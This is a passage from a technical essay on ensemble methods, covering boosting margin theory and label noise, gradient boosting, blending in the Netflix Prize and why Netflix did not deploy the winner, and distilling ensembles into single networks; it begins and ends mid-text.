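where C is a constant. The number of rounds does not appear. To see why, suppose an example has a margin of 0.5, so that 75% of the voting weight is right. If we draw 25 members at random in proportion to their voting weights, their plain majority gets this example right more than 99% of the time. An ensemble with large margins therefore behaves almost like a small panel, even if it has 1,000 members. There are far fewer possible small panels than possible large ensembles, so a good result on the training data is less likely to be luck.

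The bound is loose. With 10,000 training examples, a million possible members and every margin above 0.5, its second term is about 0.32, which allows an error of 32%. Schapire and colleagues acknowledged that their bounds become meaningful only with tens of thousands of examples and that AdaBoost performs much better than the bounds imply.

### Breiman's objection and the reply

If large margins explain low test error, an algorithm that produces larger margins should do better. Breiman built one, called arc-gv. It differs from AdaBoost only in the voting weight, from which it subtracts ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the smallest margin of any training example so far. As long as the learner keeps finding good enough members, the smallest margin approaches its largest possible value. Breiman also proved a bound based on the smallest margin alone that was sharper than the 1998 bound. But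 when he boosted 16-leaf trees, arc-gv had larger margins than AdaBoost and a higher test error in almost every case. Breiman concluded in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms* (1999) that the margin explanation "is not complete".

Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated the experiment with 500 rounds and ten random splits of each data set. They confirmed Breiman's finding but noticed that arc-gv used deeper trees.

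| Data (AdaBoost / arc-gv) | Average tree depth | Smallest margin | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 7.9 / 9.7 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 2.5 / 3.0 |
| Ionosphere | 7.2 / 8.9 | 0.77 / 0.97 | 3.5 / 7.7 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 7.4 / 7.5 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 1.0 / 1.8 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 6.7 / 7.4 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 2.0 / 2.4 |
| Splice (DNA) | 6.7 / 7.1 | 0.42 / 0.46 | 3.2 / 3.5 |

Breiman had tried to hold complexity constant by fixing the number of leaves. But allowing long branches makes many more 16-leaf trees possible, which increases K in the bound and can cancel the benefit of larger margins. The individual arc-gv trees also had a wider gap between training and test error on all five data sets.

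This defence is reasonable, but the evidence for it is uneven. On the digits 1 and 7, the two algorithms' trees were almost equally deep and overfitted almost equally, yet arc-gv made nearly twice as many errors. The big difference on ionosphere was measured on test sets of only 36 examples, so it amounts to one or two mistakes per split.

Reyzin and Schapire then removed the difference in complexity by boosting stumps, which all have two leaves. After 100 rounds, arc-gv had the larger smallest margin on three of the five data sets, but AdaBoost's average margin was two to four times as large on all five. AdaBoost had the lower test error on four, mostly by a small amount. Arc-gv had given most examples smaller margins in order to improve the worst one. Reyzin and Schapire left open whether any learner of fixed complexity would give arc-gv larger margins overall. Such a learner would allow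 a cleaner test of the theory.

Later bounds use the whole distribution of margins. Write q for the share of training examples with a margin below θ, and B for ln N · ln K / (θ²N). Apart from terms in δ, the bound of Gao and Zhou (2010), in *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting*, has the form

test error ≤ q + C·(√(q·B) + B)

If no margin is below θ, q is zero and only B remains, which shrinks as fast as Breiman's bound. If q is substantial, the square root dominates, as in 1998. Larsen and Schalburg replaced the ln N under the square root with a smaller term, ln(e/q), and their bound matches a known lower bound up to a constant factor. So for nearly all settings, nobody can prove a substantially better guarantee from margins, N and K alone. But because the guarantee has to hold for the least favourable data, it does not predict the error on a particular data set.

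AdaBoost is slightly worse than the best possible method of turning a weak learner into a strong one. *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (2025) proves that a majority vote of three large-margin classifiers is optimal, so in theory a vote among several boosted ensembles can do better than one alone.

### Mislabelled examples

AdaBoost treats a mislabelled example like any other hard one. In a round with weighted error 0.3, a misclassified example's weight grows by a factor of 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33 relative to a correctly classified one's. If every round had this error, an example misclassified in all ten rounds would outweigh one always classified correctly by 2.33¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. Weighted errors usually rise towards 0.5 as the remaining examples get harder, which slows the growth. With an error of 0.45 in every round, the ratio after ten rounds would be only about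 7 to 1.

Dietterich (1999), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, measured the effect by comparing boosting (up to 100 trees) with bagging and randomized trees (200 trees each). For the randomized trees, the learner picked each split at random from the 20 best. On 33 data sets without added noise, boosting was significantly better than a single tree on 17 and never significantly worse. It beat bagging on eight and lost on one.

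He then took nine of the data sets and changed 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels to wrong ones. The table counts the data sets on which the first method was significantly better, significantly worse, or neither.

| Wrong labels | Boosting v. one tree | Bagging v. one tree | Boosting v. bagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6–0–3 | 4–0–5 | 5–0–4 |
| 5% | 3–3–3 | 6–0–3 | 1–5–3 |
| 10% | 2–3–4 | 5–0–4 | 1–6–2 |
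| 20% | 3–6–0 | 7–0–2 | 0–6–3 |

With 5% of the labels wrong, boosting lost its lead over bagging, and with 20% wrong it was usually worse than a single tree. Dietterich warned that his significance test finds differences too often, so some individual differences may be due to chance, but the reversal is too consistent to be explained that way.

He also tracked the example weights on a medical data set with 560 mislabelled training examples and 2,240 correctly labelled ones. The mislabelled examples soon held half of the total weight, so each weighed four times as much as a correctly labelled one on average. Many of the trees trained on these weights were close to random guessing. The trees often disagreed, but their disagreement did not improve the vote.

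Bagging gained from the noise. Each bootstrap sample leaves out a different set of mislabelled examples, and Dietterich hypothesized that the wrong labels therefore affect each tree differently, so the vote can remove much of the damage. He did not test this directly, but it fits his results for randomized trees, which are all trained on every wrong label. Those trees did not disagree more as the noise increased, and they did slightly worse than bagging.

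Wyner and colleagues applied their interpolation argument to AdaBoost as well as to forests. The argument requires each wrong label to affect only its immediate surroundings, but in Dietterich's experiments, AdaBoost's reweighting let wrong labels affect entire trees.

Boosted neural networks have a similar problem. In a comparison on 23 data sets, with both trees and neural networks as members, bagging was almost always more accurate than a single predictor. Boosting sometimes gained much more, but it was sometimes less accurate than a single predictor, especially with neural networks. Further tests pointed to overfitting on noisy data. Most of the improvement came from the first few members, although boosted trees kept improving up to about 25 members.

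### A theorem about convex losses

AdaBoost also minimizes a loss, the sum of exp(−score) over the training examples, where an example's score is the total voting weight for its label minus the total for the other label. Each round adds a member to reduce this sum. A mislabelled example with a score of −10 contributes about 22,000, so a loss that grows more slowly may help. LogitBoost, a variant from the late 1990s, uses ln(1 + exp(−score)), and the same example then contributes about 10.

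Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that a gentler loss does not guarantee protection against mislabelled data if it is still convex. Their theorem covers smooth convex losses that never rise as the score rises and that approach zero for large scores, including those of AdaBoost and LogitBoost. For any such loss and any rate of random label flips between 0 and 50%, there is a data set that some weighted vote of the available members classifies perfectly, but the booster trained on it with flipped labels gets half of the original examples wrong.

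The data set has four examples, all labelled +1, which are points in the plane. One is at (1, 0), one at (γ, 5γ) and two at (γ, −γ), where γ is a small positive number. The ensemble has two members. The first member's vote is the point's first coordinate, and the second member's vote is its second coordinate. Putting all the voting weight on the first member gives every example a positive score, so all four are classified correctly.

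Suppose γ is 0.05 and 10% of the labels are flipped. AdaBoost's expected loss at any one point is lowest at a score of ½ ln 9 ≈ 1.1. To bring the three points near the origin up to that score, the first member alone would need a voting weight of about 22. Each flipped copy of (1, 0) would then have a loss of e²², more than three billion, so this weight has to stay small. Putting weight on the second member reduces the total loss more easily, because it raises the score of (γ, 5γ) faster than it lowers the scores of the two points at (γ, −γ). The total loss is lowest with voting weights of about 1.27 and 2.01. The scores are then 1.27 for the first point, 0.57 for the second and −0.04 for the last two, so the ensemble misclassifies the last two.

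When some labels are flipped, the booster makes two errors with small losses because this avoids a few with very large losses. The conflict would not arise without flipped labels, because the booster could then increase both voting weights until every score was large.

Long and Servedio also tested a larger version with 4,000 examples, 21 yes-or-no features and 10% flipped labels. A simple majority vote of the features gives the right label for every example. After 100 rounds, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost, a third variant with a gentler loss.

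Stopping early, a common defence against overfitting, does not help here. Long and Servedio show that one can rotate the four points so that the first round already produces the bad solution. Limiting the total voting weight in advance also fails, on a slightly different data set. Other researchers had proved that boosting with early stopping approaches the best possible classifier as the data grow. Their proofs assume that weighted votes of the members can get close to the lowest loss that any function could achieve. Weighted votes of the two coordinates cannot do that for these points, so the results do not conflict.

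Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, therefore attribute the failure to the choice of members. They built a booster that follows the same general recipe with a convex loss but can produce trees, nearest-neighbour rules and other models as well as weighted sums. It fails on Long and Servedio's data when it produces weighted sums, but finds the best possible predictor at any noise rate when it produces any of the other models they considered. A tree, for example, can put each of the three distinct points in its own leaf and predict +1 with 90% probability in each leaf.

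Their argument addresses the theorem but does not explain Dietterich's results, because it assumes that the training data cover every possible input. Dietterich's trees could isolate points too, and boosting them still failed under noise. With limited data, a flexible tree can isolate a single wrong label and fit it as if it were a pattern.

Another reply is to use a non-convex loss. If the loss levels off for very negative scores, the booster can abandon an example that it keeps getting wrong. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) reports that a method of this kind was much more robust than AdaBoost and LogitBoost on Long and Servedio's problem, and *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) gives experimental support for a related method, BrownBoost. However, the optimization problem is harder and may have several local minima, and there are extra parameters to tune.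 The booster may also abandon rare but correctly labelled examples.

### Turning votes into probabilities

There are two natural ways to read a probability from AdaBoost, and they can err in opposite directions. One is to use the share of voting weight, as with a forest, but this can be too low because AdaBoost lowers the margins of easy examples to raise those of hard ones. When Schapire and colleagues bagged C4.5 trees, up to half of the training examples had a margin of 1 after 1,000 rounds, while with boosting even the largest margin stayed well below 1. A label that is practically certain may therefore get a vote share of only 80%.

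The other way to turn the votes into a probability follows from the loss. If an input has the label +1 with probability p, the expected exponential loss is lowest when the total vote for +1 minus the total for −1 is ½ ln(p/(1 − p)). Solving for p turns a difference d into the probability 1/(1 + exp(−2d)). This works if the differences settle near the values that minimize the expected loss, but they keep growing when the members can fit every training label. For example, if 1,000 members have a voting weight of 0.1 each and 75% of them vote for +1, the vote share is 0.75, but the difference is 50 and the formula gives a probability about e⁻¹⁰⁰ below 1.

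In both cases the scores may rank the inputs well even though they are wrong as probabilities, so the usual fix, as for forests, is to use held-out examples to learn a mapping from scores to probabilities. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. Isotonic regression can fit any function that never decreases, which makes it more flexible, but it needs more held-out examples. Neither method can fix a bad ranking. If 10% of the held-out labels are flipped, an input that is certain to be +1 will get a probability of 90%, which is correct for its recorded label but too low for its true label.

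Boosting with log loss and ending training when the log loss on held-out data stops falling can prevent much of the distortion. The log loss of tuned boosting in Shaker and Hüllermeier's comparison showed that boosted probabilities can be very good.

### Gradient boosting

Most boosting in current use is gradient boosting, which Jerome Friedman developed around 2000. It extends step-by-step loss reduction to almost any smooth loss. It starts from a constant prediction. In each round it calculates, for every training example, which change in the prediction would reduce the loss fastest, fits a regression tree to these changes, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the prediction.

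For squared error, the desired change is the remaining error. Suppose a flat sold for 300,000 euros and the current prediction is 250,000. If the next tree predicts the missing 50,000 exactly and the fraction is 0.1, the prediction rises to 255,000. After 20 such rounds, the gap is about 6,000. For log loss, the desired change is the outcome (0 or 1) minus the predicted probability. It cannot exceed 1 in size, so a single wrong label cannot dominate a round as it can in AdaBoost. But log loss is still convex, and Long and Servedio's theorem applies to it when the members are as limited as those in the theorem.

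Gradient boosting also posed a new problem for the margin theory. In *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting*, Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020) compared AdaBoost with LightGBM, a widely used gradient booster, on forest cover data. AdaBoost had much larger margins, but LightGBM had a slightly lower test error, and LightGBM's margins shrank as training went on. Nearly all of its trees' outputs were close to zero, with only about one in 5,000 having an absolute value above 0.95. If the first tree outputs 1 for an example and the next 99 output 0, the normalized margin falls from 1 to 0.01, though no tree voted against the label. Grønlund et al. proved a refined bound that accounts for the size of the outputs, and it ranked the two methods correctly.

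### Tables in 2025 and 2026

Gradient boosting is mainly a method for tabular data, where each example is a row of numbers and categories. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) started *TabArena*, a continuously updated benchmark for such data. They reviewed 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, each with 500 to 250,000 training examples. They ran 16 models, including random forests and three gradient boosters (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), each with its default settings and up to 200 random configurations.

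By default, the prediction for each setting is already an average over eight models, each trained on a different seven eighths of the training data. Erickson and colleagues then took a weighted average over different settings of the same model, which generally gave that model its best results. This applies to boosted trees too. Boosting reduces bias but leaves some variance, which averaging separately trained boosters can reduce.

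When *TabArena* launched in June 2025, gradient-boosted trees were still strong, but the best neural networks equalled or beat them when both had this tuning and averaging. Tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many tables that take a new training set as part of their input, led on small data sets and did well even without tuning. The leaderboard changes as people submit new models, so this ranking may have changed. *TabArena* covers only data for which a random split into training and test sets is appropriate, so it does not measure performance under distribution shift.

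Pipelines that combined different kinds of model did best. The models that were strongest alone did not contribute equally to these pipelines. This is to be expected, because a model's value to a pipeline depends on both its own accuracy and how its errors differ from the other models' errors. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) also lists the need to combine settings among the benchmark's key findings. Comparing one model's averaged settings with another's single best setting can therefore rank the two models wrongly.

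## The Netflix Prize and the decision not to deploy the winner, 2006 to 2012

Bagging and boosting usually train all their members with the same learning algorithm, but the leading teams in the Netflix Prize combined many kinds of models and estimated from data how much weight to give each. Netflix, then a DVD-by-mail rental company, launched the contest on October 2, 2006, offering $1 million for predicting its customers' film ratings at least 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. Netflix never put the winning ensemble into service, so people often cite the contest as a warning against ensembles.

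Contestants received about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, from 480,189 customers on 17,770 films and series. Netflix withheld another 2.8 million ratings, revealing only the customer, title and date for each. It scored predictions by root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Always predicting the average rating gives an RMSE of 1.13. Cinematch scored about 0.95, so the target was about 0.857. A public leaderboard showed each team's score on a random half of the withheld ratings, called the quiz set. Only Netflix saw the scores on the other half, the test set, which decided the prize.

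### How blending works

A blend is a weighted sum of several models' predictions. Töscher, Jahrer and Bell (2009), in *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, describe how one part of the winning team fitted the weights:

1. Set aside 1.4 million of the known ratings, called the probe set.
2. Train each model on the remaining ratings and let it predict the probe set.
3. Use linear regression to find the weights that give the blend the smallest squared error on the probe set.
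4. Retrain each model on all known ratings with the same settings, predict the withheld ratings, and apply the weights.

The probe set is necessary because a model that had memorized every training rating would have no error on the training data and would get all the weight, even if its other predictions were worthless. David Wolpert described the general method in 1992 under the name stacked generalization, or stacking. Cross-validation can replace the fixed probe set. It splits the data into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others, so every prediction is for a rating the model has not seen.

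### Why weak models earn weight

Suppose two models have RMSEs a and b, their errors average zero, and the correlation between their errors is r. If the second model gets weight w and the first gets 1 − w,

mean squared error = (1−w)²a² + w²b² + 2w(1−w)·r·a·b

This is lowest when

w = (a² − r·a·b) / (a² + b² − 2r·a·b)

So the weaker model gets a positive weight whenever r is below a/b. The table shows what different second models add to a first model with an RMSE of 0.90.

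| Second model's RMSE | Error correlation | Its best weight | RMSE of the blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.895 |
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.888 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.900 |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | −0.45 | 0.889 |

Adding a clearly worse model with different errors helps more than adding an equally good one that is nearly a copy of the first. The weight in the bottom row is negative because when the first model's prediction is too high, the second's tends to be even higher, so subtracting part of the second cancels some of the shared error. Such weights depend heavily on an accurate estimate of r, which takes a lot of held-out data.

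Sill (2010), in *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, gives an extreme example from his time on the runner-up team, a model that used only the day of the week. Customers rated films slightly lower on Mondays and higher at weekends, so the model could improve a blend whose other members ignored the day, even though it predicted terribly on its own. The BigChaos list of predictors includes one with an RMSE of 1.115, barely better than always predicting the average.

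The stronger models also had complementary weaknesses. Bell, Bennett and colleagues (2009), in *The Million Dollar Programming Prize*, explain that nearest-neighbour models predicted a rating from the customer's ratings of similar films. These models captured close links, such as those within the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy, but mostly worked best with 50 neighbours or fewer and so ignored much of a customer's history. Matrix factorization describes each film and each customer by a list of numbers learned from the ratings, then scores their match by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the products. This captures broad tastes but misses strong links among a few films. Blending the two can therefore reduce bias as well as variance.

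In late 2008, the BigChaos team stopped optimizing each model for its own accuracy. They trained models one after another and stopped training each one when its blend with all the earlier models was most accurate. In large ensembles, this often meant training a model past its own lowest RMSE because the ensemble's RMSE was still falling. At Caltech, Yaser Abu-Mostafa used the same principle with students who worked on the Netflix data, grading them on how much their model improved the class's blend. This gave them a reason to avoid the most popular method.

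### Three years of merging

BellKor, a team of three researchers at AT&T Labs, led after one year and won the first annual Progress Prize, worth $50,000, with an improvement of 8.43% over Cinematch. Rivals had merged in the last two days to try to overtake them but reached only 8.38%. BellKor's entry was a linear blend of 107 sets of predictions, most of which contributed little. The team's report, quoted in *BellKor Algorithm Overview* (2008), gives an RMSE of 0.8793 for a blend of three sets, an improvement of about 7.6%. A blend of eleven reached 8%, so the other 96 added less than half a percentage point.

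BellKor then merged with BigChaos, a team of two researchers from Austria, and won the 2008 prize. *The BellKor 2008 Solution to the Netflix Prize* (2008) reports an RMSE of 0.8643 for BellKor's own blend. *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Prize 2008* (Töscher and Jahrer, 2008) reports 0.8616 for a linear blend of both teams' results.

The blending also became more elaborate. Jahrer, Töscher and Legenstein, in *Combining Predictions for an accurate Recommender System*, found that a simple linear combination was not optimal on the Netflix data. Sill let each model's weight vary with side information, such as how many ratings a customer or film had, which lowered his team's error from 0.8626 to 0.8613. BigChaos combined predictions with small neural networks and with gradient-boosted trees trained on bootstrap samples, then combined those blends. In the final solution, 18 results were enough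 to pass the 10% mark on the quiz set. Eleven of these were non-linear blends of other predictions, so the figure understates how many models were involved.

On June 26, 2009, a team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos reached 0.8558 on the quiz set. The team combined BellKor and BigChaos with Pragmatic Theory, two men from Quebec who had full-time jobs and no formal training in machine learning. Under the rules, everyone else had a month to beat them. Most of their strongest rivals merged into a team called The Ensemble. Sill describes its best entry as "a blend of blends of blends of blends".

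By then, overfitting to the leaderboard was a real concern. The winners fitted their last set of weights to the quiz set without seeing its ratings. For this, the regression needs the sum of x·y for each model, where x is the model's prediction and y the hidden rating. This can be computed from

x·y = ½[y² + x² − (y − x)²]

summed over the quiz set. The teams knew the variance of the hidden ratings and their own predictions, and the leaderboard score gave the sum of the squared errors. Töscher and colleagues estimated that fitting weights for 800 predictors in this way would make the quiz RMSE look about 0.0007 too good compared with the test RMSE. They used ridge regression, which shrinks the weights towards zero, and estimated that it cut the gap by about 0.0003.

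When the contest closed on July 26, The Ensemble led on the quiz set with an RMSE of 0.8553, against 0.8554 for BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos. On the test set both scored 0.8567, a 10.06% improvement. The rules gave a tie to the earlier entry, so BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won because it had submitted 20 minutes before The Ensemble. The test scores were worse than the quiz scores by 0.0014 for The Ensemble and 0.0013 for BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos. The test target was 0.0009 higher than the quiz target, which accounts for most of the difference. The remaining 0.0004 to 0.0005 is about what the winners' overfitting estimate implies.

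### What Netflix used

Netflix explained its decision in an April 2012 blog post, which Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won The Netflix $1 Million* quotes at length. BellKor had reported more than 2,000 hours of work on its 2007 entry and had handed over the code. Netflix chose the two best algorithms in it, matrix factorization and restricted Boltzmann machines (a type of neural network). Their RMSEs were 0.8914 and 0.8990, and a linear blend of the two reached 0.88. Netflix engineers adapted them to handle more than five billion ratings instead of 100 million, and to include new ratings as customers added them. Both were still in use in 2012.

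Netflix did deploy a two-member ensemble from the contest, which improved on Cinematch by roughly 7.5%, about three quarters of what the grand prize required. FlowingData's headline, *Why $1m Netflix algorithm never went to production*, is true only of the final entry. Even for that entry, accounts differ on how much Netflix borrowed. Sill wrote in 2010 that Cinematch had adopted many of the winning techniques, but Netflix's post mentions only offline tests of some of the new methods. The company's own account deserves more weight on this point than a contestant's.

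### The gain and the engineering

Netflix's first reason was that the extra accuracy it measured "did not seem to justify the engineering effort". It published no figures for the accuracy gain or the effort, so outsiders cannot check this judgement, but the contest results make it plausible. Replacing the two-member blend with the winning entry would have lowered the RMSE only from 0.88 to about 0.86. Netflix had already needed to rework two algorithms to handle its larger and constantly changing data, and the winning ensemble contained hundreds of models.

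The two deployed algorithms also show why adding more models improved accuracy so little. If the two had equal weights, their blend's RMSE of 0.88 implies a correlation of about 0.93 between their errors. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because randomness in a customer's rating enters every model's error. By the variance formula for averages, even an unlimited number of equally accurate models with that correlation would only lower the RMSE to about 0.86. This estimate is rough because Netflix rounded the blend's score to two decimals, which alone allows anything from 0.85 to 0.87.

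A better single model could replace part of an ensemble. Pragmatic Theory built one with an RMSE of 0.8713, which equalled BellKor's 107-part blend of 2007. It used what the teams had since learned about the data, such as that customers who rated dozens of films in one day had probably seen most of them long before, and that some films got better ratings in retrospect than right after viewing. Blends of such improved models were still more accurate than any one of them. Compressing an ensemble into one model, which researchers had proposed in 2006, can reduce the computation needed to run it, but someone still has to build and update the ensemble's members.

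Netflix had already gained most of the benefit at a much lower cost, and the large ensemble offered a small additional gain for a large additional cost. A company for which the last 2% or 3% of error was worth more, or whose ensemble members cost less to run, could reasonably decide to deploy the large ensemble, so Netflix's decision doesn't show that large ensembles are impractical in general.

### A different objective

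Netflix's second reason, its move from DVDs to streaming, would have applied to a single model too. The company had started streaming in 2007. DVD customers chose carefully because exchanging a disc took more than a day, and Netflix learned nothing about their viewing. With streaming, customers could try several videos in one evening, and Netflix could record whether they finished them. Amatriain's *Big & Personal* reports that the company came to use what customers played, browsed and searched for as well as their ratings.

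The task had also changed from predicting ratings to ordering a list, and a lower RMSE does not guarantee a better order. Suppose a customer would give three films 5, 4 and 3 stars. A model that predicts 4, 3 and 2 has an RMSE of 1 but puts the films in the right order. A model that predicts 4.4, 4.6 and 3 has an RMSE of 0.49 but puts the 4-star film first.

Amatriain and Basilico (2012) add in *Netflix Recommendations* that ranking by predicted rating alone can favour films that are too obscure and leave out ones that people want to watch but would not rate highly. They recommend a model that balances predicted rating against popularity. The contest's algorithms could still supply the predicted ratings for such a model, but making those predictions about two hundredths of a star more accurate mattered less than it had when Netflix set the target. Netflix later replaced star ratings with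 a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, as it announced in *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*.

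## Distilling an ensemble into one network, from 2006

Running hundreds of models for every prediction takes a lot of time and computation. In *Model Compression* (2006), Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil proposed replacing the ensemble with one small neural network. They ran the ensemble on a large set of synthetic inputs, recorded its predictions, and trained the small network to reproduce them. Synthetic inputs need no human labels, so the network can learn from far more examples than the ensemble's members were trained on.

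Ba and Caruana (2014) report in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* that the small networks trained to mimic ensembles had 1,000 times fewer parameters and were often just as accurate. FastML's *Geoff Hinton's dark knowledge* quotes Caruana as saying that compression can also make models 1,000 times faster. Researchers now call the ensemble the teacher, the small network the student, and the method distillation.

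Ba and Caruana tried distillation on speech recordings, using a network with only one hidden layer. Trained on the correct labels, the network had an error rate of 23.1% in recognizing speech sounds. They then trained a network of about the same size on the same recordings, replacing the labels with the averaged outputs of nine convolutional networks, and the error rate fell to 21.6%. The ensemble's own rate was 18.5%. The small network could evidently represent a better predictor than the one it had learned from the labels.

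### Soft targets and temperature

A classification network computes a number called a logit for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, point out that even very small probabilities carry information. A teacher may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times the probability of its being a carrot, and the label "car" does not record this difference.

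Probabilities near zero hardly affect the log loss, so a student would mostly ignore them. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the logits z by a temperature T before applying softmax:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 these are the ordinary probabilities, and a higher T makes them more even. Suppose the teacher's logits are 8 for "car", 4 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot", and an untrained student has the same logit for all three. The gradient in the table is the rate at which the loss changes with the student's logit for "car", and it determines how strongly training adjusts that logit.

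| T | Car | Garbage truck | Carrot | Gradient | Gradient × T² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | −0.648 | −0.65 |
| 4 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | −0.083 | −1.33 |
| 20 | 0.402 | 0.329 | 0.269 | −0.0034 | −1.37 |

The gradient is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T, where q and p are the student's and the teacher's softened probabilities. Dividing by T shrinks it once. A high temperature also pushes both sets of probabilities towards equality, so the difference q − p shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T too. If there are N classes and one shifts the student's logits z and the teacher's logits v so that each set averages zero, then at high temperatures

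gradient ≈ (zᵢ − vᵢ) / (N·T²)

For "car" in the example, v is 4 and z is 0, so the formula gives −4/(3 × 400) ≈ −0.0033 at T = 20, close to the exact value. The formula also implies that distillation at a high temperature amounts to matching the logits directly, as Ba and Caruana did.

The factor T² matters because the student usually trains on the true labels as well, where they are available. With a weight a between 0 and 1, the combined loss is

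loss = (1 − a) · (log loss on the true label, at temperature 1) + a · T² · (expected log loss if the teacher's probabilities were true, both at temperature T)

Without the T², raising the temperature from 4 to 20 would reduce the teacher's influence in this example by a factor of about 24 and leave the labels' influence unchanged. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

In their speech experiment, Hinton and colleagues used a slightly outdated version of the network behind Android's voice search. It assigned each short frame of sound to one of 14,000 classes. They trained ten such networks on about 2,000 hours of speech, each from different random starting weights, and distilled their average predictions into an eleventh.

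| | Frames classified correctly | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 58.9% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 61.1% | 10.7% |
| Student | 60.8% | 10.7% |

The student kept 1.9 of the ensemble's 2.2 extra percentage points at a tenth of the computation per prediction.

In another experiment, they distilled a network that recognized handwritten digits into a student whose training images included no 3s. The student could learn about 3s only from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to "3" for images of other digits. It still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they adjusted a single number, its overall bias toward answering "3". They chose that adjustment using the test set, so the figure somewhat overstates the student's accuracy.

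### The multi-view theory

The speech student was no larger than the networks it outperformed, so something in the soft targets must have helped it find a better solution. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) explain this by assuming that most images contain several features, or "views", each enough to identify the class.

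Suppose a network has to tell cars from cats. Headlights or wheels identify a car, and eyes or ears identify a cat. In each class, 80% of the images show both features, 10% show only the first and 10% show only the second. Each image also contains a faint trace of a feature from the other class, such as headlights that look a little like a cat's eyes.

During training, a network quickly learns one feature per class, and its random starting weights determine which. That feature is enough to classify 90% of the training images, which then contribute almost nothing to the gradient. Too few images remain to teach the network the other feature, so it memorizes them by their noise. It ends up with 100% accuracy on the training data and 90% on new images. Another network may learn the other feature. The chance that ten networks all learn the same feature of a class is 2 × (½)¹⁰, or about 0.2%, so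 their average almost always uses both.

The small weights an ensemble gives to other labels explain why a student can learn both features from it. A car whose headlights resemble a cat's eyes is labeled "car", but the ensemble also gives "cat" a little weight because some members detect the eyes. In other images, it gives "cat" a little weight because something resembles a cat's ears. To reproduce both patterns, the student has to learn both features, although either would have been enough to fit the training labels.

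Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for two-layer convolutional networks and many classes. If μ is the share of images that show only one feature, a single network's error is about μ/2, while the ensemble and its student each have an error of at most 0.01μ. They assume that the features are unrelated and all labels are correct. They also cover self-distillation, in which a network learns from one other network of the same design. For each class, the student learns one feature by chance and gets the teacher's feature from the soft targets. The two features differ in about half of the classes, so the student's error falls to about μ/4.

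Real networks only partly match the theory. The table gives Allen-Zhu and Li's test accuracies for three networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Accuracy (%) | Single network | Ensemble of ten | Student | Ensemble of ten students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.7 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 75.6 |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.4 | 81.1 | 79.0 | 80.4 |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 83.8 | 84.9 |

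The students kept between 40% and 72% of the ensemble's gain, although the theorem predicts they would keep nearly all of it. Averaging ten students added only one to two points, compared with three to five for the original networks, which fits the claim that the students have already learned many of the same features. Allen-Zhu and Li trained ten ResNet-34s jointly, as one large network, and reached only 68.9%, so size does not explain the ensemble's advantage.

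Allen-Zhu and Li's theory is better understood as an account of why networks' predictions vary between training runs and why one network can learn to avoid this variance. They present it instead as an alternative to the view that ensembles work by reducing variance, and point out that the single networks' accuracies differ by only a few tenths of a point. But networks with equal accuracy can still make different predictions for the same image, and averaging reduces this variance. In their own example, chance decides which feature a network learns, so its prediction for a car without visible wheels varies from one training run to the next.

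### Keeping the disagreement

A student network trained only on the average of the members' predictions can give the same output when the members disagree as when they are all unsure, so it has no measure of epistemic uncertainty. In *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019) instead train the student to predict the full distribution of the members' probabilities.

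Their student outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of probabilities with one positive parameter per class. The ratios between the parameters give the average prediction, and their sum determines how closely the members cluster around it. With two classes, parameters of (50, 50) describe members that nearly all predict close to 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Parameters of (0.5, 0.5) have the same average but a standard deviation of 35 points, so most members are confident and contradict each other. Training adjusts the parameters to make the members' actual predictions as likely as possible.

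Malinin and colleagues distilled ensembles of 100 networks and tested how well each model's uncertainty separated familiar from unfamiliar images. The score is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 50%. They used disagreement as the uncertainty measure for the ensemble and the Dirichlet students, and the uncertainty of the prediction itself for the other models. LSUN is a collection of photographs of scenes.

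| Familiar / unfamiliar images | Single network | Ensemble | Student of the average | Dirichlet student | Dirichlet student, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
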